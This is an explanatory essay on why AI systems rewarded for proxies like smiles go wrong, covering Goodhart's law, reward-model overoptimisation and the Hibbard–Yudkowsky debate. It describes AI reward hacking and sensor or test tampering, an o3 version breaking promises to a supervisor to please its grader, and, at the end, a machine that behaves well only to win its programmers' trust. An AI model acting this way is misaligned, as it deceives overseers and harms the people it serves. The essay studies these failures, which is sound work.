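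Before the launch, Aeon tried the system for three months in eight stores with about 3,400 employees. The Express Tribune's *Japanese supermarket uses AI to measure employee smiles* reports that "service attitude" improved by up to 1.6 times. "Up to" normally means the best result, not the average. If the figure came from the system's own scores, it shows that people can learn to score higher on a smile test, which the museum visitors had already demonstrated. Only a separate measure, such as complaints or return visits, could show that customers were more satisfied.

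The score is even less informative about the staff. Sociologists use the term *emotional labour* for the work of displaying the feelings a job calls for, whether or not the worker has them. A smile score rewards the display without measuring the effort behind it. It could rise because staff had come to enjoy their work, or because tired staff had learned which expressions scored well on camera. *Sinister or Revolutionary?* (Fisher, 2024) quotes critics of Aeon's system who called it "another form of customer harassment", using the usual Japanese expression for the abuse of staff by customers.

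Aeon Kyushu, another company in the same group, had already asked its employees about such abuse. In slides for a symposium at Japan's labour ministry, the company reports that its union demanded protection from abusive customers in 2021, and that the union and management surveyed the whole workforce the following year (Aeon Kyushu, 2025). Employees said they needed a manual for dealing with these customers, training, and care for staff afterwards. The survey, which was not about smile scores, revealed needs that a camera pointed at the same employees' faces would have missed, especially if they were smiling at the customers who abused them.

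## Why the most smiles and the most wellbeing come apart

The drawing program that learned from viewers' faces had almost the same target as Bostrom's imaginary machine, but the program made better drawings, while the machine paralyses everyone. The outcomes differ mostly because the machine has more ways to get smiles.

### The routes to more smiles

Roughly in order of the power they need, the routes are:

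1. *Do the person good.* A system that can only talk can tell a joke or help someone with a tax return.
2. *Flatter.* This also takes only words, but the system has to work out what each person would like to hear.
3. *Sedate.* A drug could keep people placid and smiling whatever was going on in their lives. *Superintelligence 12* mentions acting on people's neurochemicals as an alternative to acting on their facial muscles.
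4. *Alter the face.* The system needs surgical skill, and enough control over people to operate on them against their will.
5. *Alter the sensor.* The system feeds false pictures to the camera or rewrites the count, and no longer needs anybody's face.
6. *Manufacture things the sensor counts.* Yudkowsky's molecular smiley-faces belong here. They need factories and raw materials on an enormous scale.

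The order is only rough. For example, holding a photograph up to a camera is much easier than surgery, but somebody would soon take the photograph away, so the AI would need the power to stop them for the deception to last.

The later routes also offer more smiles. People whose lives are going well smile only some of the time, while a sedated or paralysed person can smile all day. A false camera feed can show more smiles than there are people, and a factory can keep making smiley-faces until the materials run out. A system that maximises smiles will therefore abandon the first route once it can take a more productive one.

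### A worked example

An invented example shows how abruptly this can happen. A system has a list of n things it could do for someone. It can predict each option's smile score S but not its benefit W, so it picks the option with the highest S. For ordinary options, S and W each follow a bell-shaped normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. S is therefore a better proxy than real faces seem to be, since the pooled studies of feelings and expressions found an average correlation of only .30. The expected benefit of an ordinary option is half its smile score.

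One option in 10,000 is a drug with S = 10 and W = −20. An ordinary option would score 10 less than once in 10²³ tries, so the system picks the drug whenever it is on the list. The chance that it is on the list is

q = 1 − 0.9999ⁿ

If m is the average top score among n ordinary options, the expected benefit of the system's choice is

(1 − q) × 0.5 × m + q × (−20)

| Options (n) | Average top score without the drug (m) | Expected benefit without the drug | Chance that the drug is on the list (q) | Expected benefit with the drug |
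|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.1% | 0.75 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.0% | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 9.5% | −0.44 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 63.2% | −11.93 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 2.19 | 99.995% | −20.00 |

For n = 1,000, the sum is 0.9048 × 1.6207 − 0.0952 × 20, or about −0.44. Without the drug, a longer list always raises the expected benefit, although each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. With the drug, the expected benefit peaks at a little under 100 options and falls below zero between 700 and 800. The expected smile score keeps rising as the list grows, so anyone who watches only the score will see steady improvement.

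Testing the proxy in advance would give little warning. Across all the options, the drug lowers the correlation between smiles and benefit only from 0.50 to 0.47, and a researcher who checked 1,000 options at random would have a 90% chance of missing it. The size of the harm is invented, and with a milder drug the turning point would come at a longer list. But as long as the drug has the highest score, the expected benefit of choosing the top-scoring option from a long enough list is the drug's effect on people.

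### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The example combines two ways a proxy can fail. Scott Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes four, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives each a simple mathematical model.

The *regressional* form arises because choosing the highest score partly selects for error. Suppose a system books the comedian whose audience smiled the most. The comedian is probably good, but the audience probably also included people who smile at anything, so the show did less good than its smile count suggests. In the example without the drug, the best of 100 options has a smile score of 2.51 and a benefit of half that. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest form to deal with, because statistics can correct for it. Halving every score here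 makes the forecast more accurate but leaves the same option on top.

In the *extremal* form, the search reaches conditions so unusual that the old relationship no longer holds. At a dinner party, the guests who smile more are probably enjoying themselves more, but a guest who smiles for twenty-four hours straight is probably ill or drugged. *Embedded Agency* notes that this form is harder to anticipate because the change is sharp. The drug in the example fits this form, and the ordinary options contain no hint of it.

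The *causal* form occurs when somebody changes the measure without changing what it used to depend on. Wellbeing tends to produce pleasant feelings, which tend to produce smiles. A photographer who says "cheese" produces the smile directly, so this form can occur in something as ordinary as a family photograph. Bostrom's electrodes produce the pleasant feeling directly and leave the rest of the person's life unchanged.

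In the *adversarial* form, someone else manipulates the measure to serve their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story, which may not be true, that the British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. If a shop paid its assistants for every smiling customer, they might invite their friends in to smile at the camera. An AI system could manipulate a measure in the same way if it had learned to pursue something other than what its developers wanted.

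The four kinds of failure often occur together. If the drug turns up on a random list, the failure is extremal. If the system invents the drug to produce smiles, the failure is also causal.

### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

Smiles leave out most of what people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an omission of this kind must end badly. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

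- The state of the world consists of L attributes, such as health or friendship. People's utility, meaning how good they find that state, is a continuous function that rises with every attribute.
- A resource limit makes the attributes compete. Every attribute costs something, and each has a lowest possible value.
- The machine's goal is continuous and rises with every attribute it includes, but it includes fewer than L of them.
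- The machine eventually pushes this goal as high as it can go.

The first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the machine's objective ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could reduce that attribute further and use the freed resources to increase one that the objective includes.

The main theorem also requires that, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is *compact*. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. If this condition holds and some omitted attribute can fall far enough, the machine will drive people's utility to or below any level we name, however low. The converse also holds, so without compactness there is no such guarantee.

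Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends posts. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the wellbeing of the community, but the system counts only two of these. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, whichever two it counts. They also prove that small enough improvements in a proxy are real improvements if the proxy includes the attributes from which people currently gain most for the resources spent, and the machine wastes nothing.

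The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. In one of his examples, people care equally about happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A machine that maximises only happiness ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. If the world started at x = y = 3, total value has fallen from 6 to 4.25. If it started at x = y = 2, total value has risen from 4 to 4.25, although the machine has destroyed all the beauty. Compactness holds in both cases, so we cannot use it to tell whether the machine will lower or raise total value. The condition also fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, yet proxies can still do harm in such a world.

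Neth suggests a simpler condition, *Actual Balance*. It holds if something the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and any world with that thing at its minimum would be worse than today's. Full optimisation then leaves people worse off than they are today. Smiles seem to meet this condition easily. People can currently move their faces and go where they like, and hardly anyone would give up those freedoms entirely for any number of smiles.

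These results describe only where a machine ends up, not how long it takes to get there. They also assume that everything the machine's objective omits competes with everything it counts. This is plausible for a machine that turns raw materials into smiley-faces but less so for one that tells jokes, because a joke takes little away from anyone's freedom or friendships.

### How large and how common the errors are

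Other researchers leave resources out and ask how far the proxy can differ from the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proved that much depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extended this to errors that are related to the goal. If the goal and the error both follow normal distributions, and the goal varies more than the error, the goal rises without limit as the proxy rises. Among the highest scores, the proxy stops indicating which option is better, but the options are still good on average. The paper calls this benign, and the example without the drug behaves the same way.

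The result changes when the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that huge errors are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution. A huge score then usually comes from a huge error. If the errors are independent of the goal, optimising the proxy eventually stops helping. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, large errors tend to occur with low values of the goal, and optimisation drives the goal towards its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a worse case, in which the expected value of the goal falls without limit. The drug is a crude example of a large error occurring with a low value of the goal, since it combines an enormous smile score with great harm.

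*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that accuracy alone cannot guarantee that a proxy is safe. However small the share of possible states in which a machine's values may differ noticeably from people's, some set of values stays within that limit and still leads a powerful enough machine to the worst state of all. The proof constructs such a set by adding a very thin spike to people's own values at the worst state, so that the machine rates that state highest. The drug in the worked example does the same thing to a list of options.

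Including everything people care about is not enough either. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant machine that values both meals served and customer satisfaction. If it trades the two off differently from its owners, it may serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction entirely. But they acknowledge that their spike is not a natural thing for a machine to learn, and their theorem shows only that ruinous proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce one.

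*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a less contrived way for a small error to do a lot of damage. If a proxy gives even a little reward for a step towards the goal, a system may earn more reward by repeating that step than by trying to reach the goal. Making a stranger smile is often a step towards friendship, so a machine that gets a small reward for each smile might keep making strangers smile and never become anyone's friend.

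Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make the stronger claim that a fixed goal that scores only outcomes tends to lead to catastrophe once the system pursuing it is capable enough. In their model, random behaviour is safe, and doing serious harm takes competence. An untrained robot, for example, just falls over. A safe goal has to pick out the good outcomes from those the system can achieve. Because the designers don't know in advance which outcomes those will be, they need to supply something like an enormous list of acceptable ones. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. They also prove that, under mild conditions, some proxy containing very little information can still do good if the system pursues it only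 weakly.

This argument's treatment of learning is doubtful. The main proof assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. An extension lets a system learn about a whole group of similar outcomes at once, but still nothing about other groups. Human values have more structure than that. For example, someone who objects to having their face paralysed will predictably object to having their arms paralysed. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) builds on this kind of structure and proposes training a system on some proxies and testing it on others it has never seen. It agrees, however, that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps in a proxy.

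### Over-optimisation in language models

Chatbot developers have encountered a milder version of the problem. Many train a *reward model*, which learns from people's choices to predict which of two answers someone would prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. To find out when this stops working, researchers need to know how good the answers really are. They usually use a large model's scores in place of human judgments and treat them as the true, or "gold", reward. They then train smaller models on a sample of the large model's preferences to serve as the proxy.

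Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, produced the best-known curves of this kind. As they trained against the proxy, the gold reward rose and then declined. When they used reinforcement learning, the gain followed the formula

R = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chatbot's answers have moved from those it gave before this training. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and on its data. Whatever their values, the formula implies that the whole gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that skip the separate reward model, so leaving it out does not solve the problem.

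Gao and colleagues explain how a chatbot could go wrong without any intent to deceive. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and the chatbot then produces longer answers that are no better. They warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

More recent work measures how the limit depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion. They drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and collected up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in gold reward was roughly proportional to

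√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the training allows. This fitted the results very well, accounting for 97% to 99% of the variation. It implies that a system should move further from its starting point only as its data grows, and that data helps very slowly. When data is the limit, doubling the gain means raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

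Aouad and colleagues liken the process to picking the best of many normally distributed options using imperfect information, which is the worked example without the drug. This is only partly reassuring, because the experiments involve written answers to ordinary prompts, and the worst such a system can do is write a bad answer. The experiments show that over-optimisation is real and measurable, but not what would happen if one of the options were a drug.

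### Whether real systems reach the extremes

A reasonable objection is that real systems never get as far as drugs and paralysed faces. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known cases of systems exploiting their rewards have been harmless, and that developers can typically fix the goal afterwards. Developers also commonly keep a chatbot close to its original behaviour or stop training early. In the worked example, a system that compares 100 options has only a 1% chance of finding the drug.

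But 1% is the chance for a single choice. If the system makes 100 choices, each from a new list of 100 options, the chance that it picks the drug at least once is 63%. A popular chatbot makes many millions of choices, so very rare options will turn up even if it never searches hard. The example also assumes that the list is random. A system that understands why the drug produces smiles can look for it deliberately, so the drug's rarity offers no protection.

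Fixing the goal after a failure works only if people notice the failure in time and survive it. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can rule out any failure they have identified, but worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Bostrom's programmers have the same problem each time they reword the goal.

The power each route needs also depends on where a system works. Altering a face takes surgery, but a coding agent's sensor may be a file it can edit. Marklund and colleagues cite recent reports of agents that changed the tests used to score them. Flattery needs no unusual power, since even the small language model in the Reddit experiment learned it.

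The objection therefore holds for surgery and molecular smiley-faces, which are beyond any present system, but not for flattery or tampering with software. A better version of the objection concerns the system's goals rather than its power. The worked example assumes that the system always takes the option with the highest score. But a trained system might find the drug, predict that it would produce smiles, and still not use it, if training had given the system a goal other than smiles.

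## What a system rewarded for smiles would learn to want

A system's *learned goal* is what it pursues after training. Training sets this goal only indirectly, by rewarding behaviour, so systems with different goals can earn the same reward. One system may tell a joke to get a smile, while another tells the same joke to improve its audience's wellbeing. An observer couldn't tell them apart as long as jokes were all they could manage, but only the first would use the drug in the worked example.

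Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about machines rewarded for smiles on public mailing lists between 2003 and 2006, when nobody had a system capable enough to settle the matter.

### The smiley-face dispute

In May 2003, Yudkowsky objected that a machine with Hibbard's values could satisfy them with a euphoria drug or with quintillions of microscopic mannequins. Hibbard (2003) replied by email that such a machine would not be intelligent, because he took intelligence to be the ability to model the world well enough to predict the long-term effects of one's behaviour. An intelligent machine, he argued, would learn that people are happy when they have a loving family, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappy when they are lonely, ill or addicted to drugs. He compared the machine to a baby, whose love for its mother starts with touch, warmth, milk, smiles and sounds and grows much richer.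 He added that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never considered drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter in which he quoted Hibbard's original proposal and asked whether carrying it out would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley-faces. Hibbard (2006) answered that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions more accurately than people do, so pictures of smiley-faces would certainly not fool it. He also complained that Yudkowsky went straight from the proposal to a failed army project whose methods Hibbard had never suggested using.

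*Magical Categories* tells the well-known story of the army project in full. Researchers wanted a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. They trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then correctly classified another 100 photographs they had kept back for testing. In the Pentagon's own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky never found an original source for the story and warns that it may not be true. His argument requires only that such a mistake could happen, and that the extra 100 photographs would not have revealed it because they had the same flaw as the first 100.

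Hibbard considered a mistake like this a failure of intelligence. Yudkowsky (2006) replied that a network the size of a galaxy would have learned the same thing from the same photographs. In a further email, he imagined that the researchers had wanted a weather detector and had used the same photographs and labels. If the network had learned to detect tanks, they would have thought it too stupid to tell a cloudy day from a sunny one.

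Yudkowsky's central point is that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as someone wishes. Any computer can distinguish a molecular smiley-face from a smiling person, since their images have different pixels. But nothing in either image marks it as a good example of a smile. *Magical Categories* illustrates this with two small datasets, a labelled one used to train the machine and another it encounters after becoming superintelligent. The table shows two ways of extending the labels to the second dataset.

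| Objects | Label in training | If "smile" means a smiling person | If "smile" means anything smile-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three smiles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car | No | No | No |
| A new smile | None | Yes | Yes |
| Two new frowns, two cats, two galaxies and two nanofactories | None | No | No |
| Two molecular smiley-faces | None | No | Yes |

Both concepts agree with all eleven training labels, and so do many others, because the training labels logically rule out none of the 2¹¹, or 2,048, ways to label the eleven new objects. More labels help little. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images, and the number of ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles is 2 raised to that power. Each labelled image halves the number of sortings that remain possible, so a million labels reduce the exponent,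 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, by only a million. What a machine learns therefore depends heavily on its *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to prefer some concepts to others that fit the data equally well.

This is correct, but the counting alone does not show that a machine will learn a bad concept. The same count applies to cats, and neural networks have become very good at recognising cats they have never seen. Yudkowsky underestimated what networks would learn from examples. *Magical Categories* ridicules the idea of making a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves, yet AlphaZero later mastered chess with a network trained on its own games, although it also searches ahead. Researchers have to find out by experiment how well a machine's inductive bias fits human concepts.

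*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models. Each was shown 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user, in which a moral value always came with a superficial feature. For example, the user might always prefer an assistant that avoided harm and wrote formally to one that promoted justice and wrote informally. The researchers then swapped the features and asked whether the user would choose the informal assistant that avoided harm or the formal one that promoted justice. On average, the models followed the value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to go by the underlying value helped, but they still did worse than chance.

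The experiment measures inductive bias, and the models favoured the superficial feature. They had presumably learned the concepts of harm and justice from extensive training text, but they still relied more on the style. This was arguably not a mistake, because the user's choices fitted both explanations equally well. The models were also predicting somebody else's choices, which is different from acquiring a goal in training.

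Hibbard's engineers could add molecular smiley-faces to the training set and label them "no", but they would also have to anticipate every other object on which his wishes and the machine's concept differ. Yudkowsky argues that the right label depends on what the concept is for. Someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint, whereas Hibbard rejects the smiley-face at once because he knows what he wants his machine to do. Some cases also raise questions that nobody considered when labelling the examples. Pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece, for instance, could not teach a machine whether switching off a patient's life support is murder.

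By then Hibbard had revised his design so that, in the 2004 version, the machine would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, and people's agreement would reinforce what it learned. This is an improvement, because people could correct a wrong concept when they noticed it. Yudkowsky thought it did not solve the problem, because nobody would have reason to tell the machine that molecular smiley-faces don't count while it was too weak to make them. Once it could, a vast number of smiley-faces would outweigh its makers' frowns. He added that even a perfect concept of a human smile would not help much, since the machine could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

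### Not knowing and not caring

During the exchange, Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or of friendliness, and Yudkowsky said friendliness. People still confuse the claim that the machine does not know what its makers mean by "happy" with the claim that it knows, but that this knowledge has no influence on what it pursues.

A machine can misunderstand what people want during training and understand it fully later. When Yudkowsky calls the real problem "one of communication" in *Magical Categories*, he is referring to the training period, when the machine's goal is being shaped and it has only a crude idea of what people want. It may later understand them completely, as Bostrom's machine does, and still keep the goal it acquired earlier. Hibbard's confidence in the machine's intelligence therefore doesn't address Yudkowsky's worry, which is about the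 goal the machine will already have by the time it understands people well.

Yudkowsky argued in 2006 that even a clever machine would not inspect its own code and hand it back if the goal was wrong, because the machine *is* the code. In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?* describes a machine that wants only to make as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. This machine can know everything about happiness, including why people value it, and still not want it, because it correctly believes that happiness is not a cube. The page compares this to an excellent driver who doesn't want to go anywhere you would like to go.

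The distinction weakens part of Hibbard's case from 2003. A machine may learn that friendship makes people happy and still treat friendship only as a way to get happy faces, to be dropped when it finds a quicker one. Hibbard's feelings about his wife's voice do not support his case either. He would refuse the tape recording because he cares about his wife as well as the sound, but a machine that cared only about the sound might prefer the recording because it never sounds unhappy. The baby is a better example. If simple rewards such as warmth and milk can grow into love for a mother, rewards for smiles might grow into concern for the people who smile. Whether they would depends on how learned goals form, which cannot be settled from Yudkowsky's datasets.

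### Turner's question

In 2022 the AI-safety researcher Alex Turner asked what exactly goes wrong if you reward an agent for making people smile. He imagined a very large neural network controlling an agent that acts in the real world. You watch it through a webcam and press a reward button whenever something it does makes you smile. At first the agent does not know that you are watching. Training gets steadily harder until the agent is generally intelligent.

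Turner had heard two standard answers: the agent kills you and presses the button forever, or it paralyses your face into a smile. He argued that both depend on a strong claim about what the agent learns to want in training, and that nobody had shown this claim to be true. He did not know what the agent would do. He expected something to go wrong, but thought the outcome might well be bad but not horrible.

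At least five learned goals are compatible with the agent's having told good jokes throughout its training. They lead to different behaviour once other options become available:

| Learned goal | A drug would keep everyone smiling | A patient needs to hear bad news | The reward button is unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles | Gives people the drug | Keeps quiet | Leaves it alone |
| Reward | Gives people the drug, if smiles still earn reward | Keeps quiet, unless honesty earns reward | Presses it |
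| Pleasing people | Gives it to those who would be glad of it | Keeps quiet or softens the news | Leaves it alone |
| Concern for people | Withholds it | Tells the patient | Leaves it alone |
| Something unrelated | Does whatever serves that goal | Does whatever serves that goal | Does whatever serves that goal |

An agent rewarded for smiles might learn to want them, because a smile came before every reward and "make people smile" is a short description of everything the agent did well. But many other things also came before the rewards, including laughter, a person's presence and the agent's own joke. Turner saw no reason why training should make the agent want smiles in particular just because people mention them when they describe the set-up.

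As a goal, *reward* fits the training perfectly. You will sometimes smile and forget to press the button, or press it by accident. An agent that wants smiles loses a little reward then, while one that wants reward can adjust to your habits and collect more. Long training should therefore favour the agent that wants reward, provided it can work out how the button operates.

Turner argues against this in *Reward is not the optimization target*, where he compares reward to a chisel that shapes the agent's thinking. When you eat pizza with your friends, the taste triggers reward in your brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led you there. One of those thoughts may have been that seeing your friends would be fun, so you become keener on evenings with friends without necessarily having thought about reward. The comparison is good for cases like this, but people do sometimes plan with a reward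 in mind, as when they take a drug for the feeling it gives. An agent that models its own training could also plan to get reward.

An agent might instead learn to want to *please people*. This single goal would explain why jokes, compliments and small favours all earn rewards. It is also a common motive in the human writing that models are trained on. The small language model in the Reddit experiment behaved more or less as this goal predicts when it told people at fault that they were not to blame, but it may equally have learned a habit of reassuring people without having any goal.

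Hibbard hoped the system would learn *real concern for people*. Besides the baby, the best support for this outcome is that evolution gave people fairly crude rewards, yet many of them care about others for their own sake. But smiles are a poor way to teach concern. A machine that cares about you will sometimes send you to the dentist, and it loses reward each time. If such conflicts are common in training, they will push the machine away from concern and towards whatever keeps you smiling.

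*If AIs are trained on human data*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, grants that such training makes human ideas more likely to shape what a machine wants, but argues that the effect is too small to matter. Monkeys at typewriters are likewise far more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than all of Shakespeare, but they will still never do it. Their *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* adds that instilling only part of a set of good values is different from instilling the whole set with a low weight. A machine with the whole set might leave people a small share of the world, whereas one that lacks a crucial part might leave them nothing they want. This is a serious worry about a machine that can remake the world, but it is less persuasive about a chatbot, whose concern for its users could be slightly wrong in many ways and still do them good.

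Finally, the learned goal may have *nothing to do with smiles*. Turner gave 80% odds that it is very hard to train an agent that cares only about the quantities people usually discuss, such as happy people or reward, and not also about something odd, like how often it has to look at a cube in a blue room. The usual precedent is human evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, but people then invented contraception. An agent with an unrelated goal might behave well in training simply because good behaviour served that goal at the time.

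Turner expected the agent to have many separate tendencies rather than any one of these goals alone. Particular situations would trigger each tendency, so the agent might tell a joke when someone is nearby. Other researchers replied that training favours compact solutions, and that a general problem-solver with a few simple goals is more compact than a huge collection of habits. Turner answered that people are the only general intelligences we know, and they do not constantly search for ways to maximise a simple goal. A third group used the paralysed faces to show that nobody knows how to rule out such an outcome, not to predict it. This debate supports that more modest claim.

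### What language models change

Yudkowsky's imaginary machine had to learn what a smile is from eleven labelled objects. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text about smiles, happiness and misery before it is rewarded for anything, and today's models can clearly distinguish a paralysed face from a happy one. *Alignment is proven tractable* recalls Bostrom's remark that programming languages have no basic term for "happiness", and argues that language models have removed this obstacle. They can usually identify the intended meaning of an ambiguous request and can follow its spirit, for example when a child asks where to find the farm their dog went to. The post calls the problem tractable on these grounds, but does not claim that it is solved.

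Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) argues that GPT-4 should have made Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) more optimistic. GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023, gave sensible answers to moral questions and generally did what people meant. Barnett distinguishes between a machine *understanding* human values somewhere in its workings, its makers having a usable function that rates how good any outcome is (*value identification*), and the machine *caring* about that value. He accepts that MIRI never expected a superintelligence to lack understanding, but argues that it did expect value identification to be hard. He cites a talk in which Soares compared AI to the enchanted broom that floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron.

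Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people will give a thumbs-up. In his view, the complexity of human wishes matters because it makes them harder to get into a machine's *preferences*, where nothing corrects a mistake the way reality corrects a false belief. Barnett objected that he had not made the claim Yudkowsky was answering. One participant tried to state the real disagreement, suggesting that a short instruction to ask GPT what is good could perhaps now replace a long description of human values. A sceptic answered that one could as easily write an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger lacks the context and is slower than the machine, whereas a language model can be part of the machine.

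Barnett seems to be right on the narrower point that engineers no longer have to use smiles for lack of a better measure that a computer could use. They could ask a language model whether a person's life is going well, and it would reject the molecular smiley-faces without anyone having labelled them. If they used the model's judgement as the reward, though, that judgement would become a proxy too, and a powerful enough search might find outcomes that the model wrongly judges to be good. They would also still have to find out whether the system had learned to want good outcomes, favourable judgements or something else.

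Someone in the same discussion also reasonably asked the sceptics how they knew that a language model merely predicts human preferences and does not share them, and they had no experiment to offer in reply. Vojta Kovarik, another participant, was willing to grant that current models do care about what people want, but thought the important question was whether a much more powerful system would care *robustly*. Such a system would need to have no conflicting goals, apply its concern correctly in new situations, and keep that concern under far greater optimisation pressure.

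*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a 2025 page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, discusses conversations in which ChatGPT encouraged users' delusions. When asked about such behaviour in general terms, the models readily answer that it is harmful, yet they go on doing it. The page takes this as an early sign that a machine can know what is friendly without acting on it. It suggests that ChatGPT may be pursuing a particular kind of user satisfaction, an upbeat tone in users' replies or, more probably, a mixture of things too peculiar for anyone to guess.

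The page allows for another explanation: a model six hours into a conversation may fail to apply knowledge it would state if asked directly. People do this too, such as doctors who smoke despite knowing what cigarettes do, and we would not conclude that those doctors have an alien goal. The delusion cases show that knowledge is not enough to produce good behaviour, but they don't show which goal, if any, causes the bad behaviour.

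### Changing what a model believes about its reward

An experiment can distinguish between learned goals by creating a situation in which they would lead to different behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and Nitishinskaya (2026) did this for reward in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained copies of a model on invented documents about what its grader, the system that scores its work, rewards. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and another described one that rewarded honesty. The documents should have little effect on how honest a model is if it values honesty for its own sake. A model that wants the grader's approval should change its behaviour to match what it believes the grader rewards.

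In one test, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from late in capabilities-focused training had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. It broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Its written reasoning often made the choice explicit. Over the whole course of reinforcement learning, the model generally became more likely to side with the grader.

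This is the most direct evidence so far for one of the five candidates, and it goes against the idea that reward only works as a chisel. The documents could have influenced the model in another way, perhaps by making broken promises seem normal, but reasoning that openly refers to the grader makes that less likely to be the full explanation. The 87% and 9% figures come from a single scenario, and a model that does what it thinks a grader wants will not necessarily seize control of its own reward. A model may also have several goals, and this method measures only how strongly one of them affects its choices.

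Nobody has yet run the same test on a machine rewarded for smiles. Researchers could train one on documents saying that its grader now rewards frowns. If the machine wanted smiles or cared about people, it would carry on as before, but if it wanted reward, it would start trying to make people frown.

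## How smile-seeking can look like care and still be selfish

Until someone runs that experiment, people will have to judge a smile-rewarded machine mostly by how it treats them. A *smile-seeker* is a machine whose learned goal is to get smiles, while a *well-wisher* is one whose goal is for people's lives to go well. They behave alike as long as pleasing people is the easiest way to get smiles, and both are then altruistic in a broad sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people sometimes use "altruism" for any behaviour that benefits others, whatever the motive, as when a mother bear protects her cubs. In the narrower sense, an altruist acts for the other individual's sake, and only the well-wisher does that.

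### Good behaviour while the machine is weak

In a May 2003 email, Yudkowsky warned that Hibbard's design "will appear to work" while the AI either cannot physically replace people with tiny mannequins or calculates that it could not win the resulting fight. The AI would be behaving well on purpose only in the second case.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* took this further, arguing that if the machine values smiles in proportion to their number, the few it gets by pleasing its programmers are trivial compared with the number it could manufacture later. It would then behave well mainly to win the programmers' trust. It might avoid disturbing ways of getting smiles, and even tell the programmers that it had grasped the morality behind its training.

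In an invented example, 50 programmers each smile at the machine 100 times a day for ten years, giving it about 18 million smiles. Yudkowsky imagined quintillions of mannequins, and one quintillion is 10¹⁸. To a machine that maximises the expected number of smiles, an extra one-in-50-billion chance of making a quintillion mannequins is worth 20 million smiles, which is more than the programmers provide in those ten years.

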